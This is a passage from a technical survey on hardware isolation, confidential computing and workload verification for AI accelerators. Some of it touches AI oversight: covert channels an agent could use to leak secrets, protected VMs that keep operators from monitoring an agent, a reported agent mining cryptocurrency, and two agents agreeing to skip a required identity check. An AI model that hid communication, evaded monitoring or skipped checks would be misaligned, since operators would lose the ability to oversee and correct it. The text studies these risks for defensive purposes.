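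A company's internal teams may also need to keep data private from one another. If the inference service handles medical records, the physics team shouldn't see them, however much the teams trust each other. Leftover data would be a serious leak even inside the company, while revealing the length of an answer might not matter.

Covert channels can be a risk even between honest teams, because one of them may have installed a compromised software package or be running an AI agent. At 8,500 bits per second, the agent's code could send a password to a cooperating program in another instance almost immediately. An operator who needs the sandbox to block all such communication should give the agent its own accelerator and host cores, and make sure it shares no NVLink connection with a program that might receive its messages. A MIG instance may be enough for a team that only wants to stop the agent's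 mistakes from crashing other jobs.

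## Tags attached to data instead of jobs

A job's tag determines which memory the job can reach, but not where the job puts the contents. If the physics simulation can read one buffer and write to another, it can copy the first into the second without failing a check. The file-conversion service leaked the training customer's model to the AI agent this way while running under an accurate tag. A simple fault can also send data to the wrong place. On the accelerator El-Hadedy used, a job's output address is a value in a register, so one wrong write to that register sends the result to the wrong buffer.

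A data tag is metadata that hardware checks or passes on when a program uses the data it is attached to. Suppose the training customer's model carried a tag that limited it to that customer, and every copy inherited the tag. The conversion service could still put a copy in the agent's folder, but the agent's code couldn't read it.

### How restrictions combine

A tag can represent a set of restrictions, with an empty set for public data. When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both:

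tag(result) = tag(a) ∪ tag(b)

Say the inference service runs a model whose owner has marked the weights secret (W), and a user sends a public prompt. Somewhere in the first layer, the accelerator multiplies two weights, 0.5 and −2, by two numbers from the prompt, 3 and 1, and adds the products:

| Operation | Result | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 3 | 1.5 | {W} ∪ {} = {W} |
| −2 × 1 | −2 | {W} ∪ {} = {W} |
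| 1.5 + (−2) | −0.5 | {W} ∪ {W} = {W} |

The result is secret even though half the inputs were public. This is reasonable, because anyone who saw the results for two different prompts could usually solve for both weights. If user 17 had marked the prompt private (U17), the result would carry the tags {W, U17}, and only a program with permission for both tags could read it.

Information can also escape through a program's decisions. A program could test a secret bit, then write a public 1 if the bit is set and a public 0 otherwise. Neither constant has a restriction, but the output reveals the bit. To catch this, the hardware also has to tag the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. After the test, the program counter carries the secret tag, and the hardware applies that tag to whatever the program writes.

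Not every design with data tags applies the rule:

| Design | What carries a tag | Who can set it | Does it follow data into results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loki | Each word or page of physical memory | A small trusted monitor | No |
| SAFE | Each word in memory and registers | Trusted software, through rules | Yes |
| CHERI | Each place that can hold a pointer | The hardware | Only from one pointer to another |
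| Arm's Memory Tagging Extension | Each 16 bytes of memory, and each pointer | The program itself | No |

### Loki: tags that survive a compromised kernel

Page tables protect memory only if the kernel sets them up correctly. An attacker who controls the kernel can map another program's page at a new address and read it. Zeldovich, Kannan and colleagues presented Loki in 2008 in *Hardware Enforcement of Application Security Policies Using Tagged Memory*. Loki attaches a 32-bit tag to the physical memory, so the page keeps its tag wherever the kernel maps it.

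The processor has a small cache that lists the tags the running code may use and whether it may read, write or execute data with each tag. It checks this cache at every instruction fetch, load and store. If a tag isn't in the cache, the processor switches to a privileged mode that even the kernel can't enter and runs a program called the monitor. The monitor looks up the policy, then either adds the permission to the cache or refuses the access.

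Zeldovich and colleagues built Loki on an FPGA and adapted HiStar, a research operating system that already labelled files and processes. Each running thread gets its own instance of the kernel, with only that thread's permissions. If the AI agent's code took over its kernel instance, it would not gain access to the inference service's memory.

This halved the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. The trusted software shrank from 11,600 lines of code to 5,200. Programs ran up to 4% slower, and the processor needed 19% more lookup tables.

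A 32-bit tag on every 32-bit word would double the memory a program needs, so Loki can give a whole 4 KB page one tag, which adds about 0.1% to memory use. Starting a new process also took 55% longer without page tags, compared with 1% longer with them.

Loki doesn't pass tags from inputs to results. HiStar's labels partly make up for this, because a thread that takes on a label to read secret data can no longer modify anything without that label. If the conversion service read the customer's model in this way, it could no longer write to the agent's folder. The restriction applies to everything the thread does afterwards, including work unrelated to the model.

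Two cooperating programs can still communicate if one of them has compromised the kernel. One program could allocate many pages of memory and free only the odd-numbered ones to send a 1, or the even-numbered ones to send a 0. The prototype also leaves most device drivers inside the monitor. A device that reads memory directly would need its own check. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest either a list of tags for each device or an IOMMU.

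### SAFE: a check on every instruction

SAFE applies the propagation rule. *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform* (DeHon, Karel and colleagues, 2011) proposed a new processor, operating system and programming language, all built around tags. Every word has a tag as large as a pointer, so the tag can hold the address of a longer description, such as a list of restrictions.

For each instruction, the processor looks up the tags of the instruction, its inputs and the program counter in a cache of rules. The matching rule determines whether the instruction may run and what tag its result gets. The lookup happens alongside the calculation, so it takes no extra time if the rule is in the cache. If the rule is missing, trusted software works it out and adds it to the cache.

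SAFE checks tags when data leaves the machine, and it also checks whether a program has the right to read a value each time the program uses it. To add two numbers, a program needs permission to read both. DeHon and colleagues call the idea of letting untrusted code compute freely with secrets and checking tags only when data leaves "dangerously misleading", because code that can see a secret may leak it through timing, which tags don't record.

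In *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing*, Dhawan, Hriţcu and colleagues (2015) measured the overhead of this kind of checking in a simulated processor. They enforced four policies at once, including one that marks each result with the sources of its inputs and of the code that produced it. Ordinary programs can't change tags or add rules.

A simple version with 64-bit tags on 64-bit words used about 220% more energy and slowed some programs by more than 300%. The researchers then used short codes for the tags in current use and exploited the fact that neighbouring words often share a tag. These changes typically reduced the slowdown to less than 10% and the extra energy to less than 60%, but on-chip memory still took up 110% more area.

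The rule cache works because programs use far fewer combinations of tags than they could. With 34 sources, about 17 billion sets are possible, but Dhawan and colleagues saw no more than about 10,000 in practice.

### CHERI: pointers that programs can't forge

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) uses tags to control which memory a program can reach. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, and a program can try any number as an address. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers, and permissions such as "read only".

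A hidden bit records whether the capability is valid. Programs can't address the memory that holds this bit. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the hardware clears the bit. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions. Even if the AI agent's code guessed every visible bit of a capability for another program's buffer and wrote them to memory, the hidden bit would stay at 0 and the hardware would not accept the result as a pointer.

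The hidden bit does not record whether data is secret. A program with one capability to read secret weights and another to write to a public buffer can copy the weights into the buffer.

*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a GPU can use CHERI without most of the extra register storage this would normally require. That storage made GPUs seem a poor fit, because capabilities double the size of each register and GPUs hold registers for hundreds of thousands of threads. When 32 threads process neighbouring elements of an array, their addresses differ but their bounds and permissions are usually the same, so the chip can store those once.

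This reduced the extra register storage from 103% to 14%, and the researchers forecast 7% with help from the compiler. Programs ran 1.6% slower on average. When the researchers rewrote the same benchmarks in Rust, which checks bounds in software, the checks slowed them by 34%. The prototype has only one multiprocessor, so these results don't show how CHERI would affect the memory system that connects many of them.

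### CHERI for existing accelerators

Redesigning every accelerator to understand capabilities would be a lot of work. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, instead put a checker between unmodified accelerators and memory. For a job that multiplies matrices A and B and stores the result in C, their CapChecker works as follows:

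1. The host processor allocates the three buffers and sends the checker a capability for each, over a connection that the accelerator can't use.
2. The checker stores each capability in a table under a task number and a pointer number.
3. When the accelerator requests memory, the checker uses those numbers to find the capability, then checks the address and whether the job may read or write there.
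4. It forwards permitted requests and reports the others to the processor. If the accelerator overwrites a capability in memory, the checker clears its hidden bit.

An IOMMU checks whole pages, usually 4 KB each, so it can't stop a job from reading past the end of one buffer into another on the same page. It also needs more entries for larger buffers. With 4 KB pages, a 16 MB matrix takes 4,096 entries in an IOMMU but one in CapChecker.

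Some accelerators send requests for all their buffers through a single port, so the port doesn't show which buffer a request is for. The driver therefore puts the pointer number in the top 8 bits of each address. A faulty address calculation inside the accelerator could change those bits and let a job reach its other buffers. It could not let the job reach another task's buffers, because the task number comes from the hardware connection.

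Cheng and colleagues built the system on an FPGA with a CHERI processor and tested 19 benchmarks, each on eight copies of an accelerator. CapChecker slowed the benchmarks by 1.4% on average and increased circuit area by around 15%. One very short benchmark slowed by 30%, from 3,863 clock cycles to 5,020. The researchers also saw buffer overflows in most of the accelerator programs when they supplied certain test data, so the errors CapChecker targets do occur.

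The design assumes that the kernel, driver and hardware are trustworthy, and it doesn't cover side channels. It also doesn't support GPUs or TPUs, because the host processor must allocate all memory before a job starts, so CapChecker in its current form couldn't protect the example server. In an April 2026 talk, *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*, Cheng still listed dynamic memory management as future work.

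### Tags that programs set themselves

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and puts another 4-bit tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. If the two differ when a program uses the pointer, the processor reports an error. When the inference service allocates a buffer, its memory allocator gives the buffer and its pointer the same tag. If a bug later makes the service read past the end of the buffer, it will probably reach memory with a different tag. With randomly chosen tags, about one in 16 of these bad reads goes undetected.

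The allocator is part of the program and sets tags with ordinary, unprivileged instructions, so the AI agent's code could do the same. If it gave all of its memory and pointers the same tag, no check would ever fail, and only the page tables would keep it from reaching another process's memory. The extension helps find mistakes in non-malicious programs and makes them harder to attack from outside, but it doesn't restrict a malicious program.

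Dhawan and colleagues' memory-safety policy also matches tags on pointers with tags on memory, but it allows about 2⁶⁰ tag values instead of 16, and programs can't set them directly.

### Why everything in a neural network becomes secret

A propagation rule is most useful when some results depend on secrets and others don't. In a neural network, nearly every output depends on nearly every weight. Each first-layer result combines many inputs and weights, and each second-layer result combines many first-layer results, so after a few layers everything carries the secret mark. Marking only one layer's weights would hardly help, because every output depends on that layer.

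If the inference service's model answers that Paris is the capital of France, the answer carries the same tag as the weights, and hardware that strictly enforces tags won't release it. The tag records that the weights influenced the answer, but not how much the answer reveals about them, so a one-word answer gets the same tag as a complete copy of the weights.

Training spreads marks in the same way. Each training step adjusts the weights using a batch of data, so one batch of medical records could put a "medical" restriction on every weight it changes, and then on every answer later computed from those weights.

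Someone therefore has to be trusted to remove marks, a step security researchers call declassification. DeHon and colleagues say that any realistic system needs it, but they list its effect on a system's guarantees as an open problem. Without declassification, SAFE aims to guarantee that secret inputs can't influence public outputs, except through effects such as timing. But a commercial model's secret weights are meant to influence its public outputs.

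Designers can limit the damage by keeping the part of the software that removes marks small. SAFE supports this with a gate, which lets one party run a specific function with another party's permissions. The model's owner could supply a gate that takes the model's final scores, picks the next token and removes only the W mark from it. If user 17's prompt was private, the token would keep the U17 mark, and the hardware would block it from being sent to user 18. Even if the rest of the service's software had bugs, it could not send out the weights directly.

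Tagging data would also help with batching, where one command processes rows from 32 users, but the hardware would have to track a tag for each number. If it tagged the command's whole output, each row would carry all 32 users' restrictions, and no single user could read an answer. None of the designs above tracks secrecy inside a GPU, so the overhead is unknown.

The gate can't detect hidden meanings in answers, so compromised software could feed it false scores that make it output the weights encoded as text. The owner could guard against this by limiting how many tokens the gate releases. If the model chooses from 50,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 16 bits, so copying 7 billion 16-bit weights would take at least 7 billion tokens. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 17 tokens, so no practical limit on answer length would prevent a key from leaking.

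## Protecting tags from the machine's operator

Nearly every tag described so far depends on software that the machine's operator controls. Suppose the training customer wants proof that only its own jobs ran on accelerators 0 to 3. The operator can show it the IOMMU's settings and a log of channel numbers, but the operator could have changed the settings recently and forged the log. Even accurate tags wouldn't keep the customer's data private. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read a model's weights and its users' prompts, whatever protections the application has. Customers could compute on encrypted data instead, but the overhead is 100 to 10,000 times.

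Confidential computing leaves the operator in charge of the machine but gives the encryption keys and access checks to hardware and firmware that the operator's software can't change. The tags look similar to conventional ones, and in one case the hypervisor still chooses the tag number.

### A number that selects a key

SEV-SNP is AMD's system for protecting virtual machines. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe how the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine. It loads the key into a numbered slot in the memory controller, and no other software ever has access to it. AMD calls the slot number an address-space identifier (ASID), although here it identifies a whole virtual machine.

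When the training customer's virtual machine writes to memory, its ASID travels with the request through the caches to the memory controller, which encrypts the data with the matching key. A hypervisor that reads the same memory gets only ciphertext.

The hypervisor sets the ASID before it starts the virtual machine, but it gains little by choosing the wrong one. If it ran another machine under the customer's ASID, the hardware would refuse that machine's memory accesses because its pages belong to a different ASID. An ASID is a poor long-term identifier for a customer, though, because a processor typically has only a few hundred, and the hypervisor has to reuse them when it hosts more protected machines than that.

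Encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from swapping one encrypted page for another or restoring an old copy. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table with an entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at what address that machine should see it, and whether the machine has accepted it. Asad and colleagues trace an attempted swap:

1. The customer's virtual machine stores data at address A, which the hypervisor has placed in physical page X.
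2. The hypervisor assigns physical page Y to the same machine and the same address, then changes its page table so that A leads to Y.
3. Assigning a page always clears the "accepted" mark, and only the virtual machine can set it again.
4. The machine reads A, and the hardware raises a fault because nobody has accepted page Y.

The virtual machine has a record of already accepting a page at A, so it should stop running. If it accepted the new page, the hypervisor could switch freely between X and Y.

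Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also gives each protected virtual machine its own key, and the upper bits of the physical address contain the key's number. A software module signed by Intel, which the hypervisor can call but not alter, controls which pages belong to which virtual machine.

### Four worlds on Arm

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) assigns each page of physical memory to one of four address spaces, or worlds: normal, secure, realm and root. Protected virtual machines run in the realm world, and the ordinary hypervisor runs in the normal world. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues explain in *ACAI* that a table records each page's world, and that the cores and the SMMU check it on every memory access. If the hypervisor requests a realm page, the check fails. Only the most privileged firmware, in the root world, can change the table.

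The training customer and the inference service would both be in the realm world, so this check can't keep them apart. A small trusted hypervisor called the Realm Management Monitor separates them with page tables. The customer has to trust this program, whereas AMD's hardware itself compares the numbers assigned to different virtual machines.

### Carrying the protection to a device

The training customer's data also needs protection on its way to the GPU. On AMD's processors, a device's memory request normally carries no ASID, so the memory controller cannot select a key, and the IOMMU blocks the device from private pages. The virtual machine therefore usually encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in unprotected memory, and the device fetches and decrypts it. Sridhara and colleagues count three copies and two software encryption or decryption steps per transfer.

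Two PCIe standards can remove this detour. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware at each end of the link encrypts packets and detects changes to them. This stops someone from tapping the link, but Sridhara and colleagues warn that an untrusted hypervisor can obtain the keys. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), the device locks its configuration, and the virtual machine checks the device and accepts it. A bit in each encrypted packet then marks traffic that belongs to a protected virtual machine. The bit doesn't identify which virtual machine, so the IOMMU still needs the requester ID. On recent AMD processors, according to Asad and colleagues, an accepted device can read and write private memory directly.

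### An attested launch on a confidential GPU

Suppose the training customer will send its model only to a genuine GPU that the operator can't look into. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode since the H100 but publishes little about how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip. With one H100 and an AMD host, a launch could go as follows:

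1. **Measuring the virtual machine.** The AMD Secure Processor computes a digest of the machine's initial contents and signs it with a key that derives from fuses in the chip. The customer, on its own computer, checks the signature against AMD's certificates and the digest against the image it built.
2. **Starting the GPU.** The GPU's security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
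3. **Measuring the GPU.** The GPU produces a report with 64 records, each containing a digest of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It signs the report with a key derived partly from the firmware's measurements, so different firmware would produce a different key.
4. **Verifying the report.** A program inside the virtual machine checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads the expected digests for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report.
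5. **Releasing the key.** If everything matches, the virtual machine can set the GPU to "ready", and the customer sends it the key that decrypts the model.

The customer has to check the virtual machine first because the GPU's verifier runs inside it. Without that check, the operator could substitute a verifier that approves any GPU.

Once confidential mode is on, a firewall in the GPU blocks most access from the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16 MB region through which the host normally reaches the control registers, and 99.78% of their reads returned zero. Another 1,042 fields returned other values, and NVIDIA doesn't document what they all do. The GPU can also wipe its memory and delete its session keys before the host regains access, which would keep the next tenant from reading leftover data.

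Traffic over PCIe was less well hidden. The driver encrypted the contents of its calls to the GPU's management processor but left most of the surrounding metadata readable. An operator could follow the progress of these calls and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the queue's pointers. Gu and colleagues couldn't assess the path that CUDA programs use because NVIDIA keeps that software closed.

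### What the signatures leave out

The two signed reports show that a genuine processor started a particular virtual machine, and that a genuine GPU had particular firmware and settings. Neither describes the work that follows. If the customer's image contains a general-purpose mathematics library, the reports would be the same whether the customer used it to train a model, serve one or run a physics simulation.

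A correct digest doesn't show that the software is safe. If the image has a backdoor, the hardware will measure and sign it like any other. A program can also go wrong after a clean launch. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who exploits a bug in a robot's control program to make it launch the wrong vision model. Both models are legitimate and unmodified, so a check on each GPU function as it loads would pass, but the robot may no longer detect obstacles.

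WarpGuard records which GPU functions the host program launches, where in its code it launches them, and with how many threads. It also tracks the path each function takes as it runs. A verifier compares these records with what the program should do. The prototype ran on a small Jetson board. It trusts the operating system and the driver, so its records would be no use against someone who controls them.

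The reports also don't cover the machine's surroundings. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that reports from TDX and SEV-SNP don't show where the machine is, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) adds that they don't link it to a cloud provider.

All of this assumes that the chip maker's keys are safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret that attestation relies on in AMD's older Milan processors. Anyone with that secret could forge attestation reports for the affected chip.

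### Leaving out the host processor

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the host, so a customer has to trust the host processor as well as the GPU. Three research designs take different approaches.

ACAI extends Arm's CCA to accelerators and assigns each one to a single protected virtual machine. It marks the accelerator as part of the realm world and keeps the processor's page tables consistent with the SMMU's for the memory that the processor and accelerator share. If the hypervisor could change the SMMU's tables alone, it could give another device access to the customer's data. ACAI needs one copy per transfer and no software encryption. Even so, Sridhara and colleagues estimate an average overhead of 43.5% for GPU programs and 12.1% for FPGA programs, compared with no protection. No processor with CCA was available, so they combined results from a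 simulator and an older Arm board.

*CRONUS*, by Jiang, Qi and colleagues, lets several tenants share an accelerator. It builds on TrustZone and gives each accelerator its own trusted operating system, which contains little more than the driver. A job that uses a processor and a GPU becomes two protected programs that call each other through trusted memory. The tenant trusts only the operating systems for the accelerators it uses, and if one fails, CRONUS restarts it in hundreds of milliseconds without rebooting the server. Protection added less than 7.1% to computation time, and sharing raised an accelerator's throughput by up to 63.4%. But CRONUS relies on methods such as MIG to separate tenants inside the accelerator, so leaks between MIG instances would remain.

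Ascend-CC, a 2024 design for NPUs, excludes the host processor from the trusted computing base. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks the order of incoming operations.

| Design | What it needs | What the tenant trusts on the host |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's current GPUs | Security processors in the GPU, and a host with SEV-SNP or TDX | The processor, its security firmware and the tenant's own virtual machine |
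| ACAI | A processor with Arm's CCA, and an accelerator with its own protection | The processor, Arm's firmware and monitor, and the tenant's own virtual machine |
| CRONUS | A processor with TrustZone, and ordinary accelerators | The processor, its secure-world software and a small operating system for each accelerator in use |
| Ascend-CC | An NPU that controls access to its own memory | Nothing |

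The order of operations matters because a host could combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. Suppose the customer has approved one function that decrypts a layer's weights and another that copies a buffer to the host. Each has a proper use, but a host that runs the second on the output of the first gets the decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. Ascend-CC checks the sequence of operations. An organisation could also merge its operations into a few large functions and verify that no combination of them leaks data.

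The SL5 standard, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, sets out what an AI company would need to resist the most capable state attackers. It lists two other gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host processor's TEE for memory isolation and code verification, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The standard would require accelerators to:

- block the host from sensitive memory without relying on host software;
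- encrypt the links between chips;
- run only signed code, including each operation within a workload;
- resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted.

Chip makers need years to add such features. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but they leave open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time and whether checking sequences is feasible for real training and inference.

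On Hopper, a confidential tenant whose job spans several GPUs takes all the connected ones. Blackwell's B300 can instead give confidential tenants sets of one, two, four or eight GPUs on a shared NVLink network, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). On the example server, the training customer could have accelerators 0 to 3 as one set, but the inference service's three would have to be split into a pair and a single. The host still manages the network's switches. A tenant can check the GPUs' mode and the network state visible from its virtual machine, but not the software that controls the switches.

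### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode now slows a model only slightly if the GPU spends most of its time calculating. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100s, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. Encryption slows transfers much more than arithmetic. If it adds 0.5 milliseconds to each batch, a 10-millisecond batch takes 5% longer and a 50-millisecond batch takes 1% longer.

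Confidential computing affects more than the throughput of a single GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which tests seven models on a server with eight B200s and an Intel host, also measures latency and the loss of NVLink bandwidth. It assumes the system is secure and does not measure attestation or start-up time. Confidential mode can also reduce capacity. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode than outside it.

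### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the deterministic memory encryption in current TEEs, which produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address until the key changes. The attacks exploit this to extract secrets, using equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to *Proof of Cloud*. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack also breaks NVIDIA's confidential GPU attestation, which relies on the protected virtual machine.

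Neither processor maker treats this as a flaw to fix. AMD's advisory, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. AMD does have a partial defence against physical attacks that make different memory addresses lead to the same place. Its current firmware checks for such addresses at startup, and attestation reports show whether the check ran. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that one version of the attack evades a check made only at startup.

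The vendors' position is reasonable if the threat is a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, or a cloud employee with remote access. It is much weaker if the threat is the operator, which owns the building and can open the server. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the company running the hypervisor is usually also the one that houses the hardware, so SEV-SNP guards against the company's hypervisor but relies on the same company to keep the hardware physically secure. A guarded data centre keeps outsiders away from the memory slots, but not the owner. An inspector who suspects the owner of secret training would therefore need some physical control over the machine, such as seals or visits, before relying on its attestation reports.

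### Hidden from the operator, hidden from oversight

SEV-SNP also prevents the operator's monitoring software from reading a protected virtual machine's memory. If the customer on accelerators 0 to 3 began training a model that the operator's rules prohibit, the operator couldn't detect it this way. Nor could the operator monitor the AI agent this way if a tenant ran it in a protected virtual machine. By contrast, Guillotine's hypervisor must be able to pause a model and read its memory.

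The operator still controls the power, the network and the schedule, and it can shut down a protected virtual machine at any time. It can also watch what leaves the machine. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the ROME agent's mining from its network traffic, which encrypting the agent's memory would not have hidden. Some of the remaining signals are flaws for the customer. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the metadata they found exposed, which would protect customers but leave an overseer with less to observe.

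Putting an agreed monitor inside the protected virtual machine could reconcile the two. SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels there, and Asad and colleagues describe trusted software that runs at the highest level and handles sensitive operations for the guest's operating system. A monitor could run at that level and inspect the guest's memory without giving the operator access, and an inspector could use the attestation report to confirm that the monitor was part of the image. The customer would have to agree to this, and the monitor would also need to observe the GPU, because most of the work in a training run happens there.

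## Tracing AI computation to a responsible party

Suppose a company complains that a program on the example server broke into its website at 2:14 one morning. The operator finds in its network logs that the traffic came from the AI agent's sandbox. The company wants to know who is responsible, but hardware can provide only part of the answer.

### From a chip to a person

To attribute a computation, an investigator has to connect a hardware context (such as a channel on accelerator 7) to a job, the job to an account, and the account to a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that a court can hold liable. For AI work, the investigator also needs to know which model did the work and which instruction started it.

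| Link | Evidence | Can hardware supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware context to job | The kernel driver's records, or an attested launch | Partly, because a launch report covers only the software a job started with |
| Job to account | The scheduler's records and login credentials | No, although a security chip can protect the account's key |
| Account to legal person | Contracts, payments and identity documents | No |
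| Job to model | A digest of the weights that the job loaded | Yes, if trusted software finds the right weights |
| Model to instruction | Prompts and transcripts | Hardware can sign them so that later changes show, but software has to collect them |

An error at one step can lead an investigator to the wrong party. If a thief logged in with a physics group's password, the records would correctly lead to the group's account, and the investigator would wrongly blame the group.

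The agent's computation can also involve several parties. Its code runs on accelerator 7, but the language model that wrote the code may run on the inference service's accelerators or in another company's data centre. The instruction may have come from the tenant's employee or from a web page that the agent read. A tag on accelerator 7 identifies only the tenant that rented the sandbox.

Organisations can partly settle in advance who is responsible for an AI computation. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a registry that lists a human owner, a purpose and a set of permissions for every AI agent and automated account. They say most organisations have no clear owner for their agents' identities. They also want a verifiable record each time one agent delegates work to another.

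Ordinary software should enforce such rules, because agents may not follow them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a test in which two agents agreed to skip an identity check that their stated policy required.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a hardware-signed record of what a chip ran, which an outside party can verify. The most detailed proposal is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed. The proposal is for agreements between states about projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it would not cover something as small as the agent's sandbox.

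The proposal relies on secure boot, a feature that makes a chip start only system software with an approved signature. That software then keeps the records. If accelerators 0 to 3 belonged to a large cluster of this kind, the training customer's job would go through these steps:

1. **Declaration.** The customer loads the job and declares that it is training. In a fixed format, the customer also lists the memory locations or data packets that will hold the model's weights and the training data. The code needs no separate declaration, because the customer has to load it onto the host processors anyway.
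2. **Recording.** The system software logs the job's activity and signs the log.
3. **Checking.** An inspector tests the log on a computer that both sides trust, or inside a protected environment. The environment can limit the result to a few bits, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", so that the inspector doesn't learn the customer's secrets.

The system software could also do the checking itself while the job runs. Either way, the customer's declaration is at first just a label, like "purpose: simulation" in Kubernetes, and is useful only when checked against what the chips did. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their results in an all-reduce operation, which involves the model's weights. If the memory that supposedly holds the weights is never involved, the declaration is probably false.

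The inspector needs to check more than what enters and leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that a customer could hide a prohibited model's weights in harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster.

A customer could also write deceptive code. A "training" program might simply overwrite the weights with those of a finished model hidden in the training data. To make this harder, the inspector could require the program to change its weights only in this form:

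Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ = ∇L(f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ))

Here Wᵢ is the weights at step i, and f(Xᵢ; Wᵢ) is the model's output for a batch of data Xᵢ. L measures the error, and gᵢ is its gradient, which shows how the error would change with each weight. The rule u turns the gradients into an update. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting u to, say, 10,000 characters of Python, which would leave little room to hide a model. The inspector could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which combination of checks would rule out every fake.

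### Missing certificates

A customer could delete any certificates it wanted to hide and show the inspector the rest. A chip could prevent this by recording how many certificates it has issued in a counter that can only increase. The inspector would request a signed copy of the count and include a fresh random number in the request, as in attestation.

An inspector can also add up the computing time. Accelerators 0 to 3 provide 4 × 24 × 30 = 2,880 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the customer's certificates cover 2,500 of these, the other 380 need an explanation, since the chips may have been idle or may have run something the customer didn't disclose. This method works only if the inspector knows how many chips the customer has and how long they were running.

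The sum also has to include work that isn't AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that the group could move the physics simulation to ordinary processors, or replace it with a neural network that does the same task, which would bring it under the AI rules. If the simulation stayed on the accelerators, they suggest the inspector could classify it from its code and data movements, or examine it openly if it wasn't sensitive.

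The inspector could also rerun part of a simulation. Long simulations usually save their state at intervals, so the inspector could start from one saved state, run the program and see whether it reaches the next. This would confirm that the simulation was real, but the group might have exaggerated how much computing time the simulation needed and used the difference for training, so the inspector would also have to time the rerun.

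### Chips that keep no records

A cluster may contain some chips that follow the rules and others that don't. If someone alters accelerator 3 so that it keeps no log, accelerators 0 to 2 still issue accurate certificates, but accelerator 3 can exchange data with other altered chips without recording it. An altered host processor could also give unrecorded instructions to a compliant accelerator.

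Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a certificate from its neighbours, signed by the inspector, showing that they run the required software. Alternatively, the cluster's main host processor could list every connected chip in the workload certificate, which would reveal an extra or missing chip. That list is worthless if the host processor has itself been altered. A chip could also be replaced by another after passing the check, so the chips would need to encrypt their connections or repeat the check from time to time.

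None of this would reveal an undeclared data centre. The paper suggests using intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers to find those. Staff can also provide information that a chip can't, such as who ordered a training run.

### Meters and guarantee processors

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on measurement. A chip would at least report how much computation it had done. It might also use a classifier to report whether the work looked like AI, or provide evidence that a training run had not used a particular dataset. Today's chips already count operations and memory accesses, but users can reset those counters, so the paper proposes meters that users can't control.

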